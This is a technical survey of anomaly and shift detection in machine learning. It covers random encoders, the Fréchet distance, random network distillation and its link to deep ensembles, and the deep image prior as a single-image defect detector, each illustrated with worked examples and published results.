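An untrained encoder can't show whether a shift harms a classifier, because its features have nothing to do with that classifier. An alarm from the encoder is a reason to investigate, but engineers still need labels or a test that involves the classifier. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between detectable and harmful shifts in chest X-ray monitoring.

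### Later comparisons of encoders

Kübler and colleagues repeated the *Failing Loudly* experiments with tests that learn from the data. They used half of each batch to train a model to tell the batches apart, and the other half to check whether it could. On raw pixels, their test detected 67% of shifts with 1,000 images, compared with 61% for the kernel test with the untrained encoder. With 50 images or fewer, the test with the untrained encoder detected slightly more shifts, since it doesn't have to set aside half the data for training.

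The six-point lead at 1,000 images comes almost entirely from the missing-class shift. Without that shift, the averages are 66% and 65%. Kübler and colleagues report higher rates on it than sampling error should produce with the removals that Rabanser and colleagues describe, so the two teams may have simulated it differently.

The two methods are also better at detecting different kinds of shift. For the weakest noise, the learned test detected 63% and the untrained encoder 7%. The raw pixels therefore contained evidence of the noise that the encoder's 32 numbers did not preserve well enough for the kernel test. For medium rotation, movement and zoom, the untrained encoder detected 70% and the learned test 30%.

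Results on medical images are less favourable to random encoders. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared a random ResNet-50 with four trained versions on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They reduced each embedding to its first 32 principal components and applied the kernel test. With 250 examinations, all the trained encoders detected at least 80% of the shifts caused by a change of mammography scanner, while the random one detected less than 80%. A test on the outputs of the diagnostic model detected only 25%.

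This result may not apply to every random encoder. Ordinary image networks with random weights also did much worse than PRISM-V on industrial photographs. The reduction to 32 principal components could have worsened the result, because it keeps only the directions with the most variance, which were the least useful in Sehwag and colleagues' tests.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that tests on trained features often miss changes in class proportions. When they varied the share of patients with a disease, tests on embeddings detected less than half of the shifts on average, and tests on the diagnostic model's outputs worked much better. When they varied the share of women, tests on the outputs detected less than 5% of the shifts, while tests on embeddings from encoders trained without labels detected 85% with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. Running both kinds of test together gave the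 best overall results. It also helps engineers choose a fix, because they can often correct for a changed disease rate by recalibrating the outputs but may need to retrain the model for a new scanner.

Seldon, a company that makes software for running machine-learning models, offers a randomly initialised encoder for its kernel test. The hospital monitoring system in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* uses a classifier's outputs instead, though its developers also benchmarked sparse random projections as an alternative.

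### The Fréchet distance

The same kind of comparison can evaluate a generative model, which produces new images, sounds or other data. The old batch is then real data and the new batch is generated data. Developers mostly want to rank several models, so they measure the distance between the batches without setting an alarm threshold.

The usual choice for images is the Fréchet distance. It treats the embeddings of the real and generated images as two Gaussian distributions, with means μ_r and μ_g and covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g:

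$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2 for real photographs, and 51 and 3 for generated ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Two sets with equal means and covariances have a distance of zero, even if they differ in other ways.

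Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the Fréchet distance depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature divides the Fréchet distance by four, and the features that vary most can dominate it. Distances from different embeddings are therefore not comparable, though each embedding can be used to rank the same models.

The standard embedding comes from Inception, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2023) summarise criticisms that its results are less reliable for pictures unlike those in ImageNet and that developers can lower the distance without improving the images. They illustrated the bias by searching for the real faces closest to a generated one. Inception's five matches all showed adults in caps, which are an ImageNet class. For another generated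 face, this one with glasses, none of the matches had glasses. Random networks returned faces of various ages with similar colours and brightness.

### Faces, digits and speech

In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) tried random networks to avoid ImageNet's biases. They compared 4,096 features from a pretrained VGG16 image classifier with 64 features from a randomly initialised one.

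They used measures based on neighbours instead of the Fréchet distance. They drew a sphere around each real sample that reached to its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated sample, so it falls when the generated data lack variety. Density is the average number of spheres that each generated sample falls inside, divided by five. It is about 1 when the real and generated populations are identical.

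The random and pretrained features gave similar results on generated faces. When Naeem and colleagues varied a setting that trades realism for variety, both showed the expected changes.

The results differed for data other than natural photographs. For generated handwritten digits, density was 0.047 with pretrained features and 0.491 with random ones. For recordings of spoken digits, converted into spectrograms, coverage was 0.020 with pretrained features and 0.653 with random ones. Naeem and colleagues preferred the random features because the written digits looked good and the recordings included many different digits.

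A higher score doesn't prove that random features are more accurate. Coverage also rises when an embedding loses the details that distinguish generated samples from real ones, because the two sets then overlap more. Experiments with a known change provide better evidence. When Naeem and colleagues increased the share of zeros in a set of MNIST images, coverage with random features fell steadily. When they restricted the variety of a digit generator, coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291 and density barely changed. Random features can therefore detect a large loss of variety, even though the removal of a single class often went undetected in *Failing Loudly*.

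### Colour counts more than content

Lee and colleagues tested which kinds of damage affect random features most. They applied three levels of blur, noise and colour change to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They also tested what they call class contamination, replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the photographs with images from other datasets. The Fréchet distance rose with the level of damage for every embedding, but the embeddings differed greatly in their relative sensitivity to each kind of damage.

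The table shows the distance at the highest level, divided by the distance for class contamination. A value of 2 means that the damage produced twice the distance that replacing three quarters of the photographs did.

| Embedding | Blur | Noise | Colour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| SwAV, trained without labels | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Inception, random | 7.1 | 0.19 | 24 |
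| VGG, random | 4.2 | 0.35 | 22 |
| Swin, random | 0.09 | 0.005 | 14 |
| ViT, random | 0.06 | 0.002 | 12 |

Swin and ViT are transformers, and the other networks are convolutional. With all four random networks, changing the colours had at least 11 times as much effect as replacing most of the photographs. Lee and colleagues regard the low weight on noise as an advantage because people hardly notice noise either, but people would notice at once that three quarters of the photographs came from somewhere else.

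Faulty images from a face generator gave a similar result. Lee and colleagues separated them into those with malformed faces or objects and those with acceptable faces but unusually vivid colours. They gradually mixed each group into a set of 5,000 real photographs. The malformed images increased the distance more than the vivid ones when the features were trained, but the vivid ones increased it much more when the features were random.

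Lee and colleagues also compared five pairs of generative models. Trained and random features ranked the same model higher in four pairs. In the fifth, both trained networks scored a diffusion model, ADM-U, as better, while all four random networks scored an older model, BigGAN, as better. The order was the same for all five seeds they tried, so this disagreement isn't due to one random draw.

Agreement on four of the five pairs is weak evidence, because random guessing would match the trained networks on at least four pairs 19% of the time. Two of the four pairs also include E-VDVAE, a type of model that often produces blurry images. Blur changes both trained and random features, so these were easy cases.

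Random networks can also fail for numerical reasons. The random Inception network produced extremely small features, with Fréchet distances around 10⁻¹⁴. When Lee and colleagues used its features in an MMD with a different kernel, most of the models got nearly the same score, and the blurry model came out ahead both times. That kernel adds 1 to a product of features, so rounding errors probably hid the tiny differences. Rescaling the features first, as in random network distillation, might prevent this.

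### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. No standard pretrained network exists for graphs, because graph datasets describe their nodes and edges in different ways. An untrained network would therefore be especially useful.

Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, tested graph neural networks with random weights. In these networks, each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, and the network then pools the results from all nodes into one embedding. The team used 20 network designs, ten random seeds and several collections of graphs, including grids and proteins.

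They damaged the graphs in steps. To reduce realism, they mixed in random graphs or reconnected edges at random. To reduce variety, they replaced groups of similar graphs with a single typical one or removed whole groups. For each measure, they calculated a rank correlation with the amount of damage, which is 1 if the measure rises at every step.

| Measure | Random network | Pretrained network |
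|---|---|---|
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Average of all network-based measures | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Pretraining made little difference to these correlations, but it reduced the amount of data required. The Gaussian-kernel MMD needed 42 graphs with a random network and 12 with a pretrained one to distinguish real graphs from random graphs. The choice of measure mattered far more than the choice of network. With random networks, the Fréchet distance had a correlation of 0.98 with losses of realism but only 0.44 with losses of variety, while the MMD had correlations of 0.97 and 0.95.

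The tests of realism were easy, however. Counting each node's edges, without any network, gave a correlation of 1.00 with the damage. Reconnecting edges at random changes these counts, so a high correlation shows only that an embedding responds to a change that a histogram can also detect. On the tests for loss of variety, the counts had a correlation of only 0.51, so those tests are better evidence that random graph features contain something useful.

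### Agreement with pretrained measures

Researchers often justify using random embeddings by showing that they rank models or damage in the same order as pretrained embeddings do. This argument works only if the pretrained order is right. Lee and Kim (2026) show in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that the pretrained order can be misleading.

They split the Fréchet distance into contributions from different directions in the embedding. Let T be the map that moves the real Gaussian distribution onto the generated one with the least total squared movement. The contribution of a direction w is the average squared movement along it:

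$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}(x-T(x)))^2\big]$$

The contributions of any complete set of perpendicular unit directions add up to the distance. Lee and Kim then looked for the directions that contribute most.

They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. One of Inception's 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the Fréchet distance between the two sets. This direction mainly separates cluttered scenes from simple pictures of a single subject. Running the generator for more steps improved the images according to ImageReward, which scores the quality of individual images, but it also made them simpler and increased the Fréchet distance. About two thirds of the increase came from that direction, so a model with better images could rank lower because its scenes were less cluttered.

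For video, the choice of embedding had a large effect on how much of the distance came from appearance and how much from flicker. Lee and Kim added distortions that changed from frame to frame, which caused flicker. With the standard video network, the ten main directions for appearance accounted for 66% of the distance and the ten for flicker accounted for 27%. With a network trained without labels, the shares were 18% and 61%. For generated proteins, a single direction related to the regularity of the structure accounted for 66% of the distance. The contrast between helices and sheets, two basic building blocks, accounted for only 5.5%, although 58% of the generated proteins had no sheets.

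Lee and Kim studied only pretrained networks. The large effect of colour in Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that in random image networks, a few directions related to colour and brightness would account for most of the distance. Random and pretrained measures could then agree because poor generators tend to get colours, sharpness and content wrong at the same time. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) provides related evidence from single images. It applied several detectors to five ResNet-50 classifiers with random weights. The detectors picked out certain corrupted images better than chance, even though the classifiers had not learned any classes.

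The evidence for random embeddings is stronger where researchers made a known change to the data, such as reducing the variety of digits or graphs, and checked whether the embeddings detected it. Those experiments don't depend on a pretrained measure being right. For image content, however, such tests count against random features, because malformed faces and foreign photographs had much less effect than colour.

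A stricter experiment would change the content while keeping the coarse properties fixed. For images, researchers could replace one kind of object with another after matching brightness, colour and sharpness. For graphs, they could swap the ends of edges in pairs so that every node keeps the same number of connections, and counting connections would not reveal the change. If the distance computed from a random embedding still rose as more of the data was changed, coarse differences could not explain the result.

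## Random network distillation as a novelty detector

Random network distillation trains a predictor to match the output of a frozen, randomly initialized target network and uses the squared error as the anomaly score. If the predictor is trained only on good nuts, for example, its error should be higher on a cracked one.

### A worked example

Two numbers describe each nut: x₁, its size in standard deviations from the average, and x₂, the difference between its weight and the weight expected for its size. All good nuts have x₂ = 0, so the training data lie along the x₁ axis. Both networks are linear, with one output each. The target has random weights of 0.8 and −1.1, so its output is 0.8x₁ − 1.1x₂. The predictor starts with random weights of 0.3 and 0.5.

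Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Since x₂ is always 0, the predictor's second weight never moves. The first goes from 0.3 to 0.8, which makes the copy perfect for good nuts. For any other nut, the score is

$$s(x)=(0.5x_2+1.1x_2)^2=2.56\,x_2^2$$

A nut with x₂ = 1 scores 2.56. But a nut with x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0 scores 0, even though it is 100 standard deviations larger than average, because the copy is correct along the whole line x₂ = 0, including where there were no training data. Nonlinear networks extrapolate less exactly, but a low score still shows only that the copy is accurate at that point.

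The score also depends on the random starting weights. If the predictor's second weight had started at −1.0, the factor would be 0.01 instead of 2.56. Real networks therefore have many outputs, and the score is the average of their squared errors. With standard normal starting weights, the expected score is 2x₂². With 512 outputs, the actual score varies by about 6% from seed to seed.

A single bad nut in the reference set can hide a whole type of fault from a fully trained detector, and stopping training early can prevent this. Suppose a reference set of 500 includes one bad nut, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. For each input, the difference between the predictor's weight and the target's weight shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ is that input's average squared value in the training data. Here λ is about 1 for size and 0.002 for the weight gap. At t = 10, the predictor's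 weight for size is almost exactly right, and a bad nut still scores 2.46. At t = 2,000, such a nut scores less than 0.001.

### Origins in video games

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns from rewards, but in some games these are so rare that random moves almost never find one. Burda and colleagues therefore gave their agents a bonus for novelty. Older bonuses rewarded the agent when it failed to predict the next screen. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static is always unpredictable. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the target's output is a fixed function of the current screen.

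Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target output, a predictor that cannot represent the target, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. A frozen target network removes the randomness, and a large enough predictor can represent that network, but training can still fail to find the best predictor.

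In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the distillation bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents without a bonus and 400 for agents rewarded for failing to predict the next screen. The human average was 4,753. Once the agents had collected the rewards they could reach reliably, they often kept putting themselves in danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations may have stayed novel because the agents seldom reached them.

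"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also tests the method on handwritten digits. The predictor is trained on zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit, then tested on new images of that digit. Its error falls as the number of training images of that digit rises, so the error tracks familiarity.

### The link to deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same task. Where their predictions disagree, the training data do not determine the answer, so researchers use the variance of the predictions to measure uncertainty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the distillation error measures the same uncertainty when the networks are infinitely wide.

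Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which describes how much a training step on input x′ changes the output at input x. In an infinitely wide network this kernel stays constant throughout training, so the end result has an exact formula. Let d(x) be the difference between the predictor and the target before training, and let X be the training inputs. After training, the difference is

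$$\epsilon(x)=d(x)-\Theta_{xX}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,d(X)$$

Training removes the second term. In the nut example, where d(x) is −0.5x₁ + 1.6x₂, that term is −0.5x₁. The score is the square of what remains, 1.6x₂.

The same formula describes how far one member of an ensemble ends up from the ensemble's expected prediction, except that the member's own starting function takes the place of d. If all the networks have the same architecture, d is the difference between two independent random functions of the same kind, so it has twice the variance of one. This is where the factor of one half comes from in Zanger and colleagues' theorem:

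$$\frac12\cdot\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\epsilon_i(x)^2\;\overset{D}{=}\;\hat\sigma^2_{K+1}(x)$$

The left side is half the average squared error of a predictor with K outputs, and the right side is the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks. The D means that the two sides have the same distribution, though they can differ in any draw. A corollary in the same paper omits the factor of one half, but its proof divides by two. The factor doesn't affect AUROC because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

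The ensemble variance in this limit doesn't depend on the training labels. An ensemble trained to predict the strength of nuts would have the same variance as one trained to predict their price, even if a crack affects only strength. The theorem implies that distillation is as good a detector as an ensemble in this limit and requires training only one network, but it doesn't establish whether either method detects cracks.

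*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* had earlier connected errors of this kind to Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it with data. It proved that the errors give uncertainty estimates at least as high as those of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm. An anomaly can still get a low score, because the Bayesian uncertainty may be low for an unfamiliar input.

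### What the theorem assumes

The assumption of infinite width is the furthest from practice. In that limit, each weight moves so little that the network's internal features never change, whereas real predictors do learn features. In *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, Choi and Chung (2019) trained a linear classifier on the 15th-layer features of a distillation predictor, and it labelled 42.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 36.6% using features from random weights. Zanger and colleagues say it is an open question how well their result carries over to finite networks that learn features.

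The theorem also requires the predictor, the target and the ensemble members to share the same architecture. Burda and colleagues gave the predictor extra layers, as did Choi and Chung, so the equality doesn't strictly apply to their detectors even at infinite width.

The theorem assumes that training continues until the copy is perfect on the reference set, in infinitely small steps that each use all the data. In practice, training takes larger steps on small random batches and stops after a set time. The stopping time can matter a lot, as the example with one bad nut shows. The theorem describes the detector that scores the bad nut at zero, but an engineer might prefer the one that stopped earlier and scores it at 2.46.

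Finally, the reference set must stay fixed, as it does for a factory with 500 photographs but not for a game-playing agent that keeps collecting new data.

Zanger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions. They compared an ensemble of 512 two-layer networks with one distillation network that had 512 outputs. The gap between the two uncertainty measures shrank sharply as the networks became wider, and the trend was already visible at practical widths. The experiment supports the theorem, but it did not use images or test anomaly detection.

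### A Bayesian variant

Ensemble variance usually differs from Bayesian uncertainty because it depends on two kernels. One is Θ, which governs training, and the other describes how the random functions vary before training. Zanger and colleagues designed a new target that makes the starting difference d vary according to Θ as well. The target is a random weighted sum of the predictor's initial gradients with respect to all its weights before the last layer. The error then has the variance

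$$\Theta_{xx}-\Theta_{xX}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\Theta_{Xx}$$

This is exactly the uncertainty that remains in Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network, and no factor of one half is needed. In the nut example there are no layers before the last, so the new target is zero. The predictor's second weight keeps its random starting value, and the expected score is x₂².

The errors of the K outputs are independent random samples. Adding one of these errors to the network's best prediction gives a plausible alternative, which is useful when a system needs a range of possible answers. In the width experiment, this variant also came closer to the matching Bayesian ensemble as the networks got wider.

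### House numbers and blurred photographs

Choi and Chung tested distillation on pairs of image collections, using one as the reference set and the other as anomalies. Both networks were versions of ResNet-34, a standard image network, and all images were 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives AUROC for the plain method and for their remedy, which adds blurred images to the training data. LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

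| Normal images | Anomalies | Plain distillation (%) | With blurred images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 21.1 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.1 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 7.9 | 98.3 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 18.4 | 96.9 |
| LSUN | House numbers | 19.0 | 98.6 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 43.0 | 79.5 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 41.0 | 99.9 |
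| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 96.3 |

The plain method often did far worse than guessing. With TinyImageNet as the normal data, a house number scored higher than a normal image in only 8% of pairs. Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it would raise the AUROC for house numbers to 78.9% but lower the AUROC for LSUN to 5.9%.

Smoothness seems to be the cause. Choi and Chung found that blurring CIFAR-10 test images lowered the average error by 8%, while adding random noise with a fifth of the image's overall strength raised it by 14%. In the nut example, suppose x₂ measures fine detail, which the predictor has not fully learned. A normal photograph with x₂ = 0.1 then scores 0.026, while a completely smooth image scores 0 because it lacks the detail that makes normal photographs hard to copy.

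The remedy uses a second random target, g₁, for blurred images. To blur an image, Choi and Chung break each colour channel into a sum of simple patterns and drop the weakest ones. The predictor f learns to copy the original target g₀ on normal images x and to copy g₁ on their blurred versions x̃:

$$\min_f\;\sum_x\lVert f(x)-g_0(x)\rVert^2+\sum_{\tilde x}\lVert f(\tilde x)-g_1(\tilde x)\rVert^2$$

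The anomaly score is still the distance between the outputs of the predictor f and the target g₀. Because the two targets give unrelated outputs, a smooth image that makes f produce an output like g₁'s now gets a high score.

For the results in the table, Choi and Chung chose the blur strength using 1,000 images from each anomaly collection, which an engineer wouldn't have for an unknown fault. They also tested a version that uses several strengths chosen from the normal images alone. With four strengths and CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it reached 96.4% on house numbers and 98.7% on LSUN. The remedy therefore doesn't depend on tuning with real anomalies, though these averages come from few random seeds.

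Choi and Chung's method depends on a good guess about what anomalies look like. When they used rotated images instead of blurred ones, the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 rose from 21.1% to 85.3%, but for LSUN it fell from 94.1% to 77.7%. For celebrity faces against CIFAR-10, rotation worked better than blurring (97.9% versus 96.3%), perhaps because faces are nearly always upright. These results fit Le Lan and Dinh's argument that a detector needs prior knowledge about anomalies.

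Blurring also doesn't address every case in which the copy matches the target too well. In 2026, Jeong and colleagues found low scores inside a ring of training points, a problem unrelated to image detail. Their remedy changes the target instead of adding artificial anomalies.

### The dispute over unfamiliar actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past situations, actions and rewards, without trying anything itself. It may greatly overestimate the value of an action that the record doesn't contain, and it can't discover the mistake by trying the action. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed to subtract a novelty score b where game-playing agents would add it. The agent's estimate of an action's value then aims at

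$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')-b(s',a')\big]$$

where r is the recorded reward, γ discounts the future, and Q is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next situation s′. Subtracting b from the recorded rewards would achieve little, because recorded actions already have low novelty scores.

Rezaeifar and colleagues found that random network distillation was unsuitable for distinguishing recorded actions from unfamiliar ones. On recordings of a simulated walking robot, the errors for recorded actions hardly differed from those for random actions, shuffled actions and actions with added noise. A trained autoencoder separated the groups much better, so they used that instead. They suggested that random networks suit images better than the continuous numbers that control a robot's joints.

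Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and got the opposite result. Distillation clearly separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones, about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. The team found that the predictor in the earlier study's public code had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor that is too small can't copy the target even on familiar data, so its errors may be large for both familiar and unfamiliar actions. They couldn't confirm this explanation because the earlier study didn't list the settings behind its published results.

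Yet agents that used the simple form of distillation still performed poorly. Nikulin and colleagues traced this to the actor, the network that chooses actions. Training adjusts the actor step by step to reduce the novelty penalty, so it requires a signal showing which direction lowers the penalty. To isolate the problem, they removed the estimated values, so that the actor was trained almost entirely to reduce the penalty. It still failed to find the recorded actions when the target received the situation and the action side by side.

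It succeeded with a design known as FiLM, in which the situation instead rescaled and shifted the target's internal values for the action. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, the penalty with FiLM pointed smoothly towards the right action from everywhere, while with the simple design it did so only close to that action. The target was random in both cases, so the difference came from the architecture.

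With this change and a better predictor design, the agent averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The best method without an ensemble scored 73.6, and the best with one scored 85.7. On harder maze tasks, the agent averaged 76.6, compared with 63.0 and 83.6, respectively.

These results are good evidence that distillation can recognise some unfamiliar actions. But random and noisy actions are easy test cases, and good performance by the whole agent doesn't prove that the detector would catch subtler ones. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) still consider the original method too weak at telling situations apart. They attribute this to inconsistent bonuses, and train the predictor on many random targets instead of one. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*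 (2025) addresses the same inconsistency by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution. Other researchers still use the original error. For example, *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains the predictor on an expert's recorded behaviour and uses the error to steer an agent towards similar behaviour.

The actor's difficulty matters less in a factory, where the detector only needs to score photographs, but the predictor's size matters in both settings. A predictor can be too small to copy the target on normal data, or so large that it also copies the target on unfamiliar data. Nikulin and colleagues avoided making the predictor larger than the target because, in tasks without images, a larger one sometimes copied the target on unfamiliar actions too.

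### What is random and what is learned

The target network keeps its random weights, but the predictor is trained on the reference set, so the detector as a whole is trained. Unlike frozen random features with a Mahalanobis distance, distillation requires choosing the predictor's size and how long to train it, and either choice can change which anomalies get a low score.

Averaging over many outputs reduces the effect of the seed, but it can't correct a bad choice of this kind. In the house-number experiments, the errors were systematic because smooth images were easier to copy. Averaging over more outputs would only have given a more precise estimate of the same low error.

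To make these choices, the engineers need photographs of some real defects, or realistic artificial ones, as well as good nuts. A low error on photographs of good nuts kept out of training shows that the copy works on normal nuts, but not that it fails on cracked ones. The engineers should also score blurred photographs of good nuts. If those score lower than the originals, the detector is likely to miss smooth anomalies.

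## The deep image prior as an anomaly detector

The detectors described so far compare new data with a reference set. Engineers can look for a defect with the deep image prior using only the photograph that contains it. They fit a randomly initialised network to the photograph, stop before the copy is perfect, and flag the parts the network has not yet reproduced well.

### Fitting a network to one photograph

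The objective that Ulyanov and colleagues used is

$$\min_\theta\;\lVert f_\theta(z)-x_0\rVert^2$$

where x₀ is the photograph, z is a fixed block of random noise and θ stands for the network's weights. The photograph is only the target and never enters the network as an input. The standard network has two million weights, so with enough steps it can reproduce almost any picture, including pure noise.

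The network fits natural pictures much sooner than it fits noise. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a similar network needed about 300 iterations to fit a clean photograph and about 3,000 to fit noise.

Ulyanov and colleagues tested how much noise early stopping removes from nine colour photographs with strong added noise. They measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where each extra 3 dB halves the squared error. The noisy photographs had a PSNR of about 20 dB. The network raised it to 29.2 dB after 1,800 steps, and to 31.0 dB when the team averaged outputs from the last steps of two runs. Non-local means, a classical method that averages similar patches, reached 30.3 dB.

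### Why smooth structure comes first

The simplest explanation applies to very wide networks that train by small steps of gradient descent. The neural tangent kernel, which also links distillation to ensembles, then splits the picture into fixed patterns that the network learns independently. After t steps, the network has reproduced this share of pattern i:

$$1-(1-\lambda_i)^t$$

Patterns with a large λ appear in the copy first. In a simple convolutional generator, the patterns are close to waves, and the longest waves have the largest λ. Suppose λ is 0.05 for the smooth shading on a nut and 0.002 for a hairline crack. After 60 steps, the copy contains 95% of the shading but only 11% of the crack. After 1,500 steps, it contains 95% of the crack too.

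Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, tested this by fitting networks to the sum of a slow wave and one ten times as fast. A convolutional network learned the slow wave in 45 iterations and the fast one in 151, while fully connected networks learned both at the same rate. When removing noise from photographs, the fully connected networks reached at most 20.5 dB, even at the best stopping time, compared with 27.5 dB for the convolutional network. A third kind of network, which computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, reached 27.6 dB. It has no convolutions but also learns low frequencies first, which supports the frequency explanation.

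Chakrabarty and Maji also built cases in which the method has to fail. They added slowly varying noise to photographs with a lot of fine detail. The network had fitted the noise after 20 iterations, before it fitted the detail, so no stopping time gave the clean photograph. By 500 iterations it had copied the noisy picture perfectly.

*On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2021) measured separate frequency bands and also found that the network learns low frequencies before high ones. This order depends on the network's design, however. In Chakrabarty and Maji's tests on waves, networks with 1,280 channels per layer generally learned the higher-frequency wave first.

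### The role of repetition

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the deep image prior can keep edges sharp, while a filter that keeps only low frequencies blurs them. Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, traced the difference to the training algorithm. The original method uses Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With noise as the input, an autoencoder reached 29.2 dB when trained with Adam but only 15.0 dB with plain gradient descent, which is worse than leaving the noise in.

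Under plain gradient descent, the hidden features of a wide network barely change, so the network applies the same crude blur to every photograph. Adam changes these features, and after 500 iterations they contained patterns from the photograph itself. The network could then combine information from similar patches in different places, much as non-local means does. Ulyanov and colleagues had seen a related effect when they used the method to fill gaps in pictures and the network continued textures from the surrounding areas.

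*Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theory that also connects fitting with repetition. A proof limited to two-layer linear networks shows that gradient descent can favour low-rank images, whose rows are all combinations of a few basic rows. A picture of vertical stripes has rank 1, however fine the stripes, because all its rows are the same.

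Both explanations predict that the network will copy plain metal early and a single crack late. They differ on a fine, regular weave, which the network should copy late if only frequency matters and earlier if repetition helps. A detector for woven fabric therefore works only if repetition helps, since otherwise it would flag the normal threads.

### From denoiser to detector

Engineers turn the method into a detector by scoring each pixel on the squared difference between the photograph and the unfinished copy. In the crack example, the copy still lacks 89% of the crack's contrast after 60 steps, but only 5% of the shading's.

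The network also reproduces noise and normal sharp edges late, so a crack stands out only if it is missing more of its contrast than they are. Habring and Holler (2023), in *Neural-Network-Based Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, describe a proof that if a penalty keeps their weights small, convolutional generators can't produce truly sharp edges in the limit of infinitely small pixels. A nut's outline and thread consist of such edges. The network may copy a smooth stain before most of the normal detail, which would make the stain hard to detect.

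### SSDnet

*A Single Image Is All You Need* (Moradi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the deep image prior to find defects in a single photograph. Its detector, SSDnet, treats the photograph as the sum of a normal pattern, an anomaly and noise. SSDnet uses an encoder–decoder based on that of the original deep image prior, but takes the photograph as input instead of random noise. The network learns to reproduce 16-by-16-pixel patches, and the anomaly score is high where it reproduces them badly.

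With the photograph as both input and target, the network could simply learn to pass every pixel through unchanged, cracks included. Moradi and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this:

- Masking hides random pixels, so the network has to infer them from the surrounding pattern.
- Patch shuffling changes which patch the network has to reproduce. On a regular grid, one good patch can stand in for another, but not for a defective one.
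- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes exact copying less useful. Moradi and colleagues found this particularly effective, but they give no comparison that isolates the effect of each technique.

SSDnet was tested on 57 photographs of defective metal grids from MVTec AD and 30 of defective dot-patterned fabric. The table gives pixel-level results.

| Detector | Grid AUROC (%) | Grid AUPRC (%) | Fabric AUROC (%) | Fabric AUPRC (%) |
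|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDnet | 99 | 60 | 98 | 67 |
| Spectral residual | 97 | 45 | 75 | 19 |
| PG-LSR | 92 | 34 | 96 | 57 |
| WinCLIP | 88 | 21 | 80 | 21 |
| GLCM | 47 | 2 | 65 | 38 |

Spectral residual searches the image's frequency spectrum for unexpected features. PG-LSR separates a low-rank pattern from the rest of the image, and GLCM uses statistics of neighbouring brightness values. WinCLIP compares parts of the image with text descriptions, using a network pretrained on 400 million image–text pairs.

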